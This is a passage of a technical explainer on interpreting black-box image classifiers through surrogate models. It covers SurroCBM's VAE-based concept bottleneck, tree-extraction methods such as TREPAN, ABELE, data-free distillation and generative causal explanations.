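# Explaining a black-box classifier through the latent concepts of a generative model trained to mimic it

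## Black-box classifiers, concepts and surrogate models

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to a bird species or a knee x-ray to a grade of arthritis. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples and store it in many numerical weights that a reader cannot interpret individually. A black-box classifier is a trained classifier that returns labels or class probabilities for its inputs but whose internals are hidden. A query is an input that someone submits to the classifier to record its output.

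Querying a black-box classifier shows its answers but not the reasons for them. One way to investigate the reasons is to train a second, more readable model to give the same answers, and then study that model. *SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a generative model, a network that can produce new images as well as analyse existing ones. The model finds a few properties along which the images vary and predicts the classifier's answer from those properties alone. It then trains further on images that it generates and the classifier labels.

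### From heat maps to concepts

Image classifiers are usually explained with heat maps (also called saliency or attribution maps), which colour each pixel by its influence on the output. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) criticises these maps for showing which region mattered but leaving people to guess which of its features was important. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of bird species. The heat maps usually highlight the head or upper body, so they look almost identical for different species. Colour, texture and beak shape all occupy the same pixels, so the maps reveal little about which of them distinguished one species from another.

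Concept-based explanations use properties that people have words for, such as wing colour, instead of pixels. Researchers use "concept" for several mathematical objects. Pan and colleagues mention directions among a network's internal activations, typical activation patterns and the latent factors of a generative model. Their method uses latent factors, which are the coordinates of the compressed code from which a generative model produces an input. A latent factor counts as a concept once a person can say what it changes in the input.

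Some models use concepts to make their predictions, while other methods use them to analyse an existing model. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) draws the same distinction. Analysis after training is called post-hoc explanation, and it is the only option when somebody else built the classifier and will not rebuild it. A post-hoc explanation may be global, describing how the classifier behaves across all inputs, or local, explaining its output on one input. In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) place their method in a smaller group that learns one global model and then derives local explanations from it. SurroCBM also belongs to that group.

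### Surrogates, fidelity and faithfulness

The readable copy is a surrogate, a second model trained to give the same answers as the classifier. In the 1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built decision trees that imitate neural networks, using each network only to answer queries. They measured each tree's accuracy, the share of test cases it classifies correctly, and its fidelity, the share on which it agrees with the network, right or wrong. On a heart-disease data set their trees reached 81.8% accuracy and 94.1% fidelity. Fidelity matters more for an explanation, because a good surrogate should repeat the classifier's mistakes.

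Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually determines the classifier's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome. In their scheme, fidelity is one test of faithfulness. It assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning, an assumption every surrogate relies on to some extent.

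### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the type of generative model that SurroCBM uses, the variational autoencoder or VAE. They suppose that some random process first produces a hidden code *z* from a simple prior distribution *p(z)*, and then produces the input *x* from a distribution *p(x|z)* that depends on the code. Nobody observes the codes, so the model has to learn both directions, from input to code and back. A pass through it takes three steps:

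1. The encoder takes an image *x* and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent factor. It thus describes a small cloud of possible codes instead of a single point.
2. The model samples one code from the cloud. For factor *j* it computes *z*ⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution. Writing the draw this way lets the training signal pass back through the random step to the encoder.
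3. The decoder turns *z* back into an image.

Training adjusts the encoder's weights φ and the decoder's weights θ together, so as to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] + D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where *q(z|x)* is the encoder's cloud of codes. The first term is the reconstruction error, which is large when the decoder gives the original image a low probability. If the decoder's distribution is Gaussian, this term comes down to the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, up to scaling and a constant, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) works out. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It grows as the cloud of codes for this image moves away from the prior. With a standard normal prior it has a closed form:

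$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big)$$

A factor with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to this sum, but it also carries no information about the image. A factor with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds about 2.3. Training therefore keeps a factor in use only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset what it adds to the sum.

Minimising the loss also maximises a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the data. The gap between the bound and the true log-probability is another Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution of codes given the image. Because this divergence is never negative, the bound can't exceed the true value.

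Penalising divergence from the prior helps with explanation because it discourages the encoder from scattering its codes and leaving empty regions between them. A code from an empty region decodes to a meaningless image. If the codes stay near the prior, one can draw a random code, or vary a single factor along its range, and usually get a recognisable image. SurroCBM does both. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) also describes the decoder as a kind of scaffolding that helps the encoder learn meaningful representations. However, nothing in the loss forces one factor to match one property. Pan and colleagues note that ordinary VAEs tend to mix properties across factors, and they add a penalty on total correlation, a measure of how far a set of latent factors is from being statistically independent.

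### The concept bottleneck and its labels

The other half of SurroCBM's design comes from the concept bottleneck model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea of splitting a classifier into two networks. The first, *g*, predicts a list of human-specified concepts from the input, and the second, *f*, predicts the label from those concepts alone, giving *f(g(x))*. For knee x-rays, the concepts are clinical findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the label is the severity of osteoarthritis. A radiologist who sees that the model has labelled an artefact as a bone spur can correct that value and see how the predicted severity changes.

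The restriction had little effect on accuracy in their tests. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a root-mean-square error of 0.418 on the grade, against 0.441 for an unrestricted network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9%, against 17.5% for an unrestricted network.

The main difficulty is labelling the concepts. The x-ray data came with 10 clinical concepts for each of 36,369 data points. The bird data came with 112 attributes for each of 11,788 photographs, or more than 1.3 million values. The bird labels were still noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 works on concept bottlenecks in *What's in the Bottle?* and write that the assumption of a fully annotated data set "rarely holds in practice".

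Some researchers borrow concept labels from a separate data set or have a vision-language model (a network that links images with text) guess them. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found problems with both approaches. A concept can look different in the separate data set than in the images under study, and a vision-language model can make consistent errors, such as always reporting "sky" and "clouds" together. Pan and colleagues object that borrowing labels from other data does not fully remove the human labour of annotation.

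Alternatively, a model can first find the separate factors that vary in the data, and people can name them afterwards. Knab and colleagues call this the bottom-up route, as opposed to the top-down route of naming concepts and then training a network to detect them. A VAE suits the bottom-up route because its decoder can show what each factor changes. However, no label links these factors to human words or to the classifier.

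### What the outsider can obtain

Explanation methods differ in how much access to the classifier they need, and the meaning of "black box" varies between papers.

At the most limited level of access, an outsider can only submit inputs to the classifier and record the labels, perhaps with class probabilities. The survey *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024) notes that commercial models typically allow only this kind of access and may not return even the probabilities. External regulators who arrive after an incident usually have the same limited access, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). This access is enough to build Craven and Shavlik's trees. In principle it is also enough for SurroCBM, which compares its own output with the classifier's.

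A classifier may supply gradients as well as probabilities. The gradient of a class probability gives, for each pixel, how fast the probability changes as that pixel changes. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assume access to both. An outsider who has only the probabilities could approximate a gradient by slightly changing one pixel at a time, but this takes more than 6,700 queries for an image of 82 by 82 pixels, and the result holds only for that image.

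Other methods need internal activations, the intermediate values that a network computes between input and output. The post-hoc concept bottlenecks that Schmalwasser and colleagues study all start from activations, so anyone who can only query the classifier cannot use them.

Terms such as "grey-box" are a poor guide to these differences because papers define them differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classes activations and even sampling probabilities as "grey-box" access, and gradients as "white-box". In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, "grey-box" means access to a deployed system's logs and prompts but not to the model's weights. It is safer to name the signal, whether answers, gradients or activations.

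### Three digits and four classifiers

The main test case for SurroCBM is small enough to check by eye. TripleMNIST is a data set that joins three images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into one picture of a three-digit number. Pan and colleagues kept only numbers whose digits are all 0, 1 or 5. Call the left, middle and right digits D1, D2 and D3. Three positions with three choices each give 27 numbers, from 000 to 555 (the paper puts the count at nine, which looks like a slip). Four black-box classifiers each perform one task on these images:

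| Task | What the classifier predicts | Possible answers | Digits that settle it | Best constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-digit | D1 | 3 | D1 | 33% |
| Parity | Whether the number is odd or even | 2 | D3 | 67% |
| Equality | Whether D2 equals D3 | 2 | D2 and D3 | 67% |
| Sum | D1 + D2 + D3 | 10 | All three | 22% |

For an image of 155, the correct answers are 1, odd, equal and 11. The last column gives the share of images a model would get right by always giving the same answer, assuming all 27 numbers are equally common. A surrogate that has learned nothing and always answers "odd" would therefore still have about 67% fidelity to an accurate parity classifier.

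D3 matters to parity, equality and the sum, and D1 to the left-digit task and the sum, so one small set of concepts could explain all four classifiers. In the simplest case, three of the surrogate's six latent factors would represent the digits, and the other three would represent slant, stroke thickness or other variation in the handwriting. The known rule of each task provides a check on the explanation, though a trained classifier may have learned some other cue that also gives the right answers.

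### The method in outline

Given an image of 155, the encoder turns it into six latent factors, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them, as in any VAE. An explanation mask then sets to zero the factors that the surrogate may not use for the equality task. The mask is a table of zeros and ones with an entry for each pair of concept and task. The remaining factors go into a soft decision tree, which should give the same answer as the equality classifier. The tree's nodes send an input left or right with a probability, so gradient descent can train it. A single loss function trains all these parts together, rewarding good reconstruction, agreement with the classifier and a simple explanation.

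The surrogate then generates more training data. For a given task, the method draws values for the factors that the mask lets through and combines each draw with several random settings of the other factors. The decoder turns each combination into an image, the classifier labels it, and training continues on these samples. The original data set therefore no longer limits the number of classifier queries.

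To interpret the result, a person first looks at latent traversals, rows of generated images in which one factor varies while the others are fixed, and names each factor that has a recognizable meaning. The mask gives the global explanation, a list of the concepts the surrogate uses for each task. The local explanation of the answer for 155 consists of that image's factor values and the path they follow through the tree. For the equality task, this explanation should ideally involve only D2 and D3.

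## Training a surrogate on invented inputs that the classifier labels

Labels are usually the scarce part of training a classifier. A radiologist has to grade every knee x-ray, for example. A surrogate doesn't have this problem, because it learns to match the classifier's answers. The classifier returns an answer for any input, so one can invent the training inputs. Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018), in *Model Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that only the number of queries one can make limits what one can learn about a trained model.

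Liu and colleagues tested this on a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees (here 500). The forest predicted whether a web page would stay of interest over time, and they trained a single tree to copy it. They scored both by the probability of ranking a lasting page above a short-lived one. The forest scored 0.889. A tree trained on the original labels scored 0.731, one trained on the forest's predictions for the same pages scored 0.856, and one trained on its predictions for invented pages, nine for each real one, scored 0.882. The invented pages came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce data that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real data.

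On the web pages, most of the gain came from the forest's labels, and the extra inputs added little. On a particle-physics data set, the extra inputs produced most of the gain. Accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.7% with the forest's labels for real data, but reached about 69% with invented data. These scores compare the tree's predictions with the true labels rather than the forest's, so they measure fidelity only indirectly.

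### Drawing one feature at a time

Craven and Shavlik had already used invented inputs for explanation in the 1990s, in their tree-building algorithm, TREPAN. An ordinary tree learner divides its training data at every node, so it chooses the splits near the bottom from a handful of examples. TREPAN generates as many more examples as it needs and uses the neural network as an oracle to label them. At each node it collects the conditions on the path from the root, for instance "age over 50" and "high cholesterol". It then draws a random value for every feature within those conditions and runs the network on the result to get the class. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 instances, real and invented together, to choose each split.

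TREPAN draws each feature's value from that feature's marginal distribution, meaning how often each value occurs in the training data regardless of the other features. It estimates this distribution by counting frequencies for discrete features and using a kind of smoothed histogram for continuous ones.

A split can be a condition of the form "at least two of these three hold", which keeps the tree short. To decide which node *n* to expand next, TREPAN computes

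$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big)$$

where reach is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the node. A node that receives 40% of inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A node that receives only 10% but agrees on half scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. Growth stops at 15 internal nodes, or earlier if the algorithm is confident that each leaf covers almost only one class.

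Craven and Shavlik compared the result with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data:

| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

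TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, although the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. They were also smaller, averaging 10 internal nodes on the protein-coding data compared with 155 for C4.5. The promoter tree is weak as an explanation because it matched the true labels slightly more often than it matched the predictions of the network it was supposed to describe.

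Drawing features separately can produce unrealistic inputs. Suppose a data set holds equal numbers of children, about 1.2 m tall and 25 kg, and adults, about 1.75 m and 75 kg. If height and weight are drawn separately, half of the invented people will have a child's height and an adult's weight, or the reverse. Even at a tree node that requires a height under 1.5 m, half would still have an adult's weight, because the weights are drawn from the whole data set. The network classifies these people too, and the tree may use splits to reproduce its answers about them. The method fails entirely for images. Drawing each pixel of a three-digit picture separately would give grey speckle without any digits, and the parity classifier would still answer "odd" or "even".

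Invented inputs can be impossible even when they preserve the correlations between features. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, distinguishes impossible inputs from unusual ones. When Burger added independent random noise to census records with five numerical features, 72.86% of the new records broke a physical limit, such as a capital gain below zero. The figure was 73.20% when the noise followed the correlations in the data. This is probably because most people have no capital gains or losses, so either kind of noise pushes each of these two values below zero about half the time. TREPAN would mostly avoid this particular fault because it draws from the recorded distribution of each feature.

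### Sampling inside the nodes of a tree

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) keeps the tree but improves the source of inputs. It first fits a mixture of Gaussians to the training data, which describes the data as several bell-shaped clusters. Features are independent within each cluster, but the clusters together can represent dependence between features. With one cluster for the children and one for the adults, few invented people would combine a child's height with an adult's weight.

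The second change concerns how the inputs reach a node. In a tree of this kind, a node corresponds to a range *s*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ *t*ᵢ for each feature *i*. The algorithm reweights every cluster *j* by the probability that its members fall inside all the ranges:

$$w_j \;\propto\; \phi_j \prod_i P_j(s_i \le x_i \le t_i)$$

Here *w*ⱼ is the cluster's new weight and φⱼ is its share of the data. *P*ⱼ, the area under the cluster's bell curve between *s*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ, is the probability that a member of the cluster falls inside the range for feature *i*. The algorithm picks a cluster using these new weights, then draws each feature from the part of that cluster's bell curve inside the range. If heights in both clusters have a standard deviation of 0.1 m, more than 99% of the samples for a node covering people under 1.5 m come from the children's cluster, and those samples have children's body weights.

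Every draw therefore lands in the node. Breiman and Shang's born-again trees (1996), an earlier way of copying a group of trees with a single tree, use rejection sampling instead. They draw from the whole distribution and discard inputs that do not reach the node. In a balanced tree, one input in 32 reaches a given node five levels down, so 1,000 usable samples take about 32,000 draws. Bastani and colleagues found that the born-again algorithm could not produce many new points at the deeper levels.

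(The name has since passed to a different problem. Vidal and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, build the smallest single tree that gives exactly the same answers as a tree ensemble. That requires the ensemble's own trees, not just its answers. Even testing whether a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble is NP-hard, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).)

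Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those built by CART, a standard algorithm, on twelve problems, and theirs had higher fidelity on every one. For classification, they measured fidelity with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and treated the black box's answers as correct. The margin was often narrow, as with 0.957 against 0.945 for a random forest on breast-cancer data. It was wider for a forest trained on prostate-cancer data, at 0.900 against 0.818. That data set has only 97 records, and invented inputs should help most when there are few real ones.

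Bastani and colleagues also prove that, as the number of samples grows, the tree converges to the one that the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited samples. This guarantees stability more than fidelity, because even the limiting tree may be too small to copy the classifier well. To measure stability in practice, they extracted ten trees from one forest that predicted diabetes risk and counted how often corresponding nodes had identical splits. With 2,000 samples, 52% did, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%. Even with 20,000 samples, then, about a third of the splits could differ on another run, although the classifier has not changed.

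To test whether people can read the trees, Bastani and colleagues recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered questions about a 31-node tree and a rule list, both copied from the diabetes forest. They did as well or better with the tree, even though it was larger. On a question about which conditions applied to patients on arthritis medication, or its equivalent for the tree, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list.

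The most useful finding came from a physician who looked at the tree. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it assigned a low risk to those who also had certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. The physician thought these patients had probably seen a doctor in the past year and received advice about diabetes. Bastani and colleagues checked the forest directly and confirmed that the pattern was present both there and in the data. The pattern matters to anyone using the forest to decide which patients need preventive care.

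### Inventing images near the one to be explained

A mixture of Gaussians can describe patient records but models photographs poorly, and Bastani and colleagues list more expressive input distributions as future work. Generative models can provide such distributions. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) uses an adversarial autoencoder, which has an encoder and a decoder like a VAE but replaces the penalty on divergence from the prior with a discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish the encoder's codes from random draws from the prior, and the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable.

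Their method, ABELE, explains one image at a time:

1. The encoder turns the image into a short code, with 4 latent factors for handwritten digits and 16 for the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set.
2. A genetic algorithm produces many similar codes. It looks for a mixture of codes whose images get the same answer as the original and codes whose images get a different one.
3. The discriminator screens out codes that do not resemble those of real images. The decoder turns the rest into images, and the classifier labels them.
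4. ABELE fits a decision tree to the codes and labels. The path that the original code follows through the tree gives a rule for its class, and the nearest paths to other classes give rules for changing it.
5. The decoder produces new images that satisfy these rules. Some keep the original class (exemplars) and some leave it (counter-exemplars).

For a handwritten 9, some exemplars closely resembled a 4 but still had a closed loop at the top. In one counter-exemplar the loop had a gap, and the classifier labeled it a 4. A person can see from these images which change matters. The rule would be harder to use because it refers to numbered latent factors with no assigned meaning. ABELE therefore presents the images, along with a heat map of the differences between them.

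Guidotti and colleagues compared ABELE's fidelity with that of LIME, a widely used method that hides patches of an image and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. ABELE scored higher on all three data sets when the classifier was a random forest. LIME scored slightly higher when the classifier was a neural network, though its scores varied more from image to image. They did not test the explanations on people. The quality of the invented images is also uncertain for complex data. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's reconstruction error was 45.12 on unseen photographs, compared with 20.26 on the ones it was trained on.

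Fidelity across a neighbourhood can also hide errors close to the input being explained. In a two-dimensional test by Burger, the squared difference between the surrogate's and the classifier's probabilities averaged 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 near the input. Burger had placed these inputs on the classifier's decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to another, so this is probably a hard case, but it is also the one in which people most want an explanation.

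### Looking for disagreement

None of these methods looks specifically for inputs that the surrogate gets wrong. Research on knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" network to copy a large "teacher", offers a way to do so. Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, train a student without any of the teacher's data. A generator turns random noise into images *x*, and the training signal for both networks is

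$$D_{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) = \sum_i t_i \log\frac{t_i}{s_i}$$

where *t*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the probabilities that teacher and student assign to class *i*. The sum is zero when they agree. If the teacher gives two classes 80% and 20% and the student gives them 50% each, it is about 0.19. Each round adjusts the generator once to increase this value and then adjusts the student ten times to reduce it. As soon as the student has learned one kind of image, that kind stops being useful to the generator, which moves on to another. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the invented points travelled along the decision boundaries.

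On CIFAR-10, the student reached 83.69% accuracy without training on any real photographs. Its teacher reached 94.73%, and the same small network trained on all 50,000 real images reached 91.04%. The method's advantage is clearer near the decision boundaries. Micaelli and Storkey changed real test images step by step until the student switched to another class, and measured how far the teacher's probability for that class differed from the student's along the way. On photographs of house numbers, the average gap was 0.09 for this student and 0.64 for a student distilled from real data, which had placed its boundaries where the teacher had none.

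To increase the disagreement, however, the generator needs the gradient of the teacher's output with respect to the image, and the reported scores also rely on the teacher's internal activations. A black-box classifier provides neither, but the principle that a surrogate learns most from queries where the two models still differ also applies to it.

### Informative queries and realistic ones

The methods compare as follows:

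| Method | Source of inputs | Choice of inputs | Model trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | Each feature's own distribution | Random, within a node's conditions | One tree for all inputs |
| Born-again trees | A distribution over whole inputs | Random, minus those that miss the node | One tree for all inputs |
| Bastani and colleagues | A Gaussian mixture | Random, within a node's conditions | One tree for all inputs |
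| ABELE | The decoder of an autoencoder | Close to one image, with both same and different answers | One tree per image |
| Micaelli and Storkey | A generator trained alongside the student | Where teacher and student disagree | A neural network |

The inputs in the last row look the most different from those in the other rows. After about a tenth of the training, most of Micaelli and Storkey's images were fine-grained patterns with little meaning to a person. Such inputs can still be useful. In a preliminary test, a simple student trained only to match its teacher on random noise classified 90% of real handwritten digits correctly. But a surrogate built for explanation has to stay small enough to read, so each split used on noise leaves one fewer for the inputs people care about.

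*Teacher Guided Training* (2022) warns that a generator trained to find hard examples can drift away from the real data. It instead trains the generator beforehand, keeps it fixed, and searches its latent codes for examples that are difficult for the student, so the search can only return inputs that the generator can already make. *Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses only the teacher's probabilities and takes nearly the opposite approach to Micaelli and Storkey. It trains a GAN on a few real images and adds to the GAN's "real" examples any invented image that the teacher classifies with high confidence, assuming that such images resemble the teacher's own training data. The confidence threshold differs by class, because a teacher trained on pictures of clothing averaged more than 99% confidence on trousers but only 75%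 on shirts.

Images classified with high confidence lie far from the decision boundaries, so on their own they would give the surrogate little information about where those boundaries are. The images also need to be varied. In *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the diversity of the invented images was critical to what the student learned from a teacher that returned only its top label. Pan and colleagues also aim for variety, but SurroCBM draws its queries at random from the surrogate's own decoder and does not search for inputs on which the surrogate and the classifier disagree. Such queries can test the classifier only on properties that the decoder has learned to reproduce. If the classifier relies on a small mark in the corner of the picture and the decoder leaves it out, no invented image will reveal that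 reliance.

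## Learning latent factors that change the classifier's output

A VAE trained only to rebuild images learns the properties that account for the most pixels, whether or not the classifier responds to them. On the three-digit images, slant affects every stroke, so a latent factor for slant improves the reconstruction, even though slant doesn't affect whether the number is odd. Two methods that preceded SurroCBM include the classifier in the training, so that some latent factors have to change its output. Pan and colleagues cite both as examples of using latent factors as concepts. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use continuous factors, while *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-Box Model Explanation* (Tran, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) uses binary ones.

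### Factors that should matter and factors that need not

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues hold that a property of the data helps explain a classifier if changing that property, while keeping the others fixed, changes the output. The changed input must also be one that could occur, because telling a loan applicant that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan is not useful. The method therefore changes the latent code and uses a decoder to produce the input.

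They split the code into *K* factors called α and *L* factors called β. The decoder *g* turns both into an image, *g*(α, β). The α factors should have a large effect on the classifier's output *Y*, and the β factors supply whatever else a realistic image needs. For the parity classifier, α should come to represent the right digit, and β the other two digits and the handwriting. The decoder treats the two groups alike, so the difference between them comes entirely from the training objective:

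$$\max_g \;\; \mathcal{C}(\alpha, Y) + \lambda \, \mathcal{D}\big(p(g(\alpha,\beta)),\, p(X)\big)$$

Here 𝒞 measures the influence of α on the output, and 𝒟 measures how closely the generated images match the distribution of the data. In the image experiments, 𝒟 is the lower bound that an ordinary VAE maximises. The weight λ balances the two terms. Without 𝒟, the decoder could score well by producing images that change the classifier's output but resemble nothing in the data.

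*Y* is the classifier's output and not the true class, so the factors should also reflect the classifier's mistakes.

### Measuring influence in bits

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use mutual information for 𝒞. It is the reduction in uncertainty about the output that comes from knowing α:

$$I(\alpha;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid\alpha)$$

*H* is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Suppose α is a fair binary factor and a two-class output *Y* matches α 90% of the time. Before α is known, both classes are equally likely, so *H*(*Y*) is 1 bit. Once α is known, the class probabilities are 90% and 10%, which leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The factor therefore provides about 0.53 bits of information about *Y*.

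Mutual information does not normally distinguish cause from correlation. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, give an example in which two devices copy the same fair coin toss. Their readings share 1 bit of mutual information, yet forcing one device to show heads does nothing to the other. Ay and Polani's alternative, information flow, uses the probabilities that result from an intervention. In the notation that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use, *do*(α) means setting α to a value regardless of what would normally determine it:

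$$I(\alpha \to Y) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\left[\sum_y p(y\mid do(\alpha))\,\log\frac{p(y\mid do(\alpha))}{\mathbb{E}_{\alpha'}\,[\,p(y\mid do(\alpha'))\,]}\right]$$

The flow between the two devices is zero.

In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' model, the two measures are equal. The α and β factors determine the image, the image determines the output, and nothing else influences α. Because the model draws α and β independently, the output has the same distribution whether α is set to a value or observed at that value. That is, *p*(*y*|*do*(α)) = *p*(*y*|α), so the formula above reduces to *I*(α;*Y*). If α and β tended to vary together, observing α would also give information about β, and mutual information would include some of β's influence. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that the causal interpretation depends on these modelling choices.

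A simpler measure is the average causal effect, the change in the average output when a binary factor switches from 0 to 1. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, show how it can fail. If an output is 1 when exactly one of two fair switches is on, flipping either switch always changes the output, but the average output stays at one half, so the average causal effect is zero.

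The equality task has the same structure. If all 27 numbers are equally common, the middle digit matches the right digit a third of the time, whatever the middle digit is. D2 and D3 therefore each carry 0 bits about the answer on their own, but together they carry 0.92 bits. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues score all the α factors jointly, so a model with both digits in α would score the full 0.92 bits. They also consider a variant that averages the information from each factor separately, which would give the same model a score of 0.

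The score also depends on how often a property varies. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the influence that a variable has in practice from the influence it could have if someone chose its values freely. They prefer to measure influence in practice, as mutual information does, because the effect of rare values is hard to estimate from sparse data. An explanation based on this measure can miss a property that is rare but decisive. Suppose a classifier gives each of two answers half the time, except that a small mark, present in 1% of images, forces the first answer. The mark provides only about 0.01 bits of information about the classifier's answer. Giving it an α factor would therefore improve the training objective very little, although an auditor would probably want to know about it.

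### Two classifiers simple enough to solve

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues first work out what a linear decoder learns under the objective. The data are points in a plane, spread equally in all directions around the centre. The decoder computes *x* = *w*_α α + *w*_β β + noise, and training determines the directions of the vectors *w*_α and *w*_β.

The first classifier separates the plane with a straight line. Its probability for class 1 is σ(*a*ᵀ*x*), where the vector *a* points straight across the line and σ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Averaged over β and the noise, whose variance is γ, the probability for a given α is

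$$p(y=1\mid\alpha) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha\, a^{T}w_\alpha}{\sqrt{1 + (a^{T}w_\beta)^2 + \gamma\lVert a\rVert^2}}\right)$$

The numerator is largest when *w*_α points in the same direction as *a*, so that changing α moves points straight across the boundary. The denominator is smallest when *w*_β is parallel to the boundary, so that changing β never moves points across it. This pair of perpendicular directions also fits the data best, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues can prove it is optimal for every λ above zero. The result extends to any number of dimensions, with one α factor and the rest β factors.

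The second classifier assigns a high probability of class 1 only to points that lie both to the right of one line and above another. Both factors are now α factors, and the two terms of the objective conflict. Moving diagonally towards the upper right changes the output most, so the influence term favours pointing both arrows along the diagonal. But the data fill the plane, and two parallel arrows can only produce points along a single line, apart from noise. With a small λ, the method learns the diagonal twice, and a reader would conclude that the classifier depends on only one property. As λ grows, the angle between the arrows widens towards a right angle.

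A large λ alone does not recover the two conditions either. Once the arrows are perpendicular and equally long, rotating both by the same angle changes neither the fit to the data nor the joint information about the output. So the method can identify the pair of factors that matters, but not which two properties the classifier tests. Any search for independent factors without labels or further assumptions faces a similar ambiguity.

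### Choosing the number of factors

*K*, *L* and λ all affect the explanation, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing them:

1. Train with β factors only, and add more until the fit to the data stops improving.
2. Convert one β factor to an α factor. Raise λ until the fit is again close to its value from step 1.
3. Repeat step 2 until further α factors no longer increase the influence term. Keep the settings from just before it levelled off.

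Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, found this description vague because it does not define when a value has levelled off or come close to another. The published code did not include the procedure, so they wrote their own version. For a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 8s, it chose one α factor, as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had, but nine β factors instead of seven and a λ of 0.001 instead of 0.05. The resulting explanations did not differ significantly, so the exact settings seem to matter little, at least on this easy task.

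The equality task could be harder for the procedure. A single α factor that represented only D2 or only D3 would carry no information about the classifier's output, so the procedure might stop before trying a second. A neural decoder could avoid this by learning one factor for whether the digits match, but that factor would only duplicate the classifier's output, without showing that the output comes from comparing two digits.

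### How a training step uses the classifier

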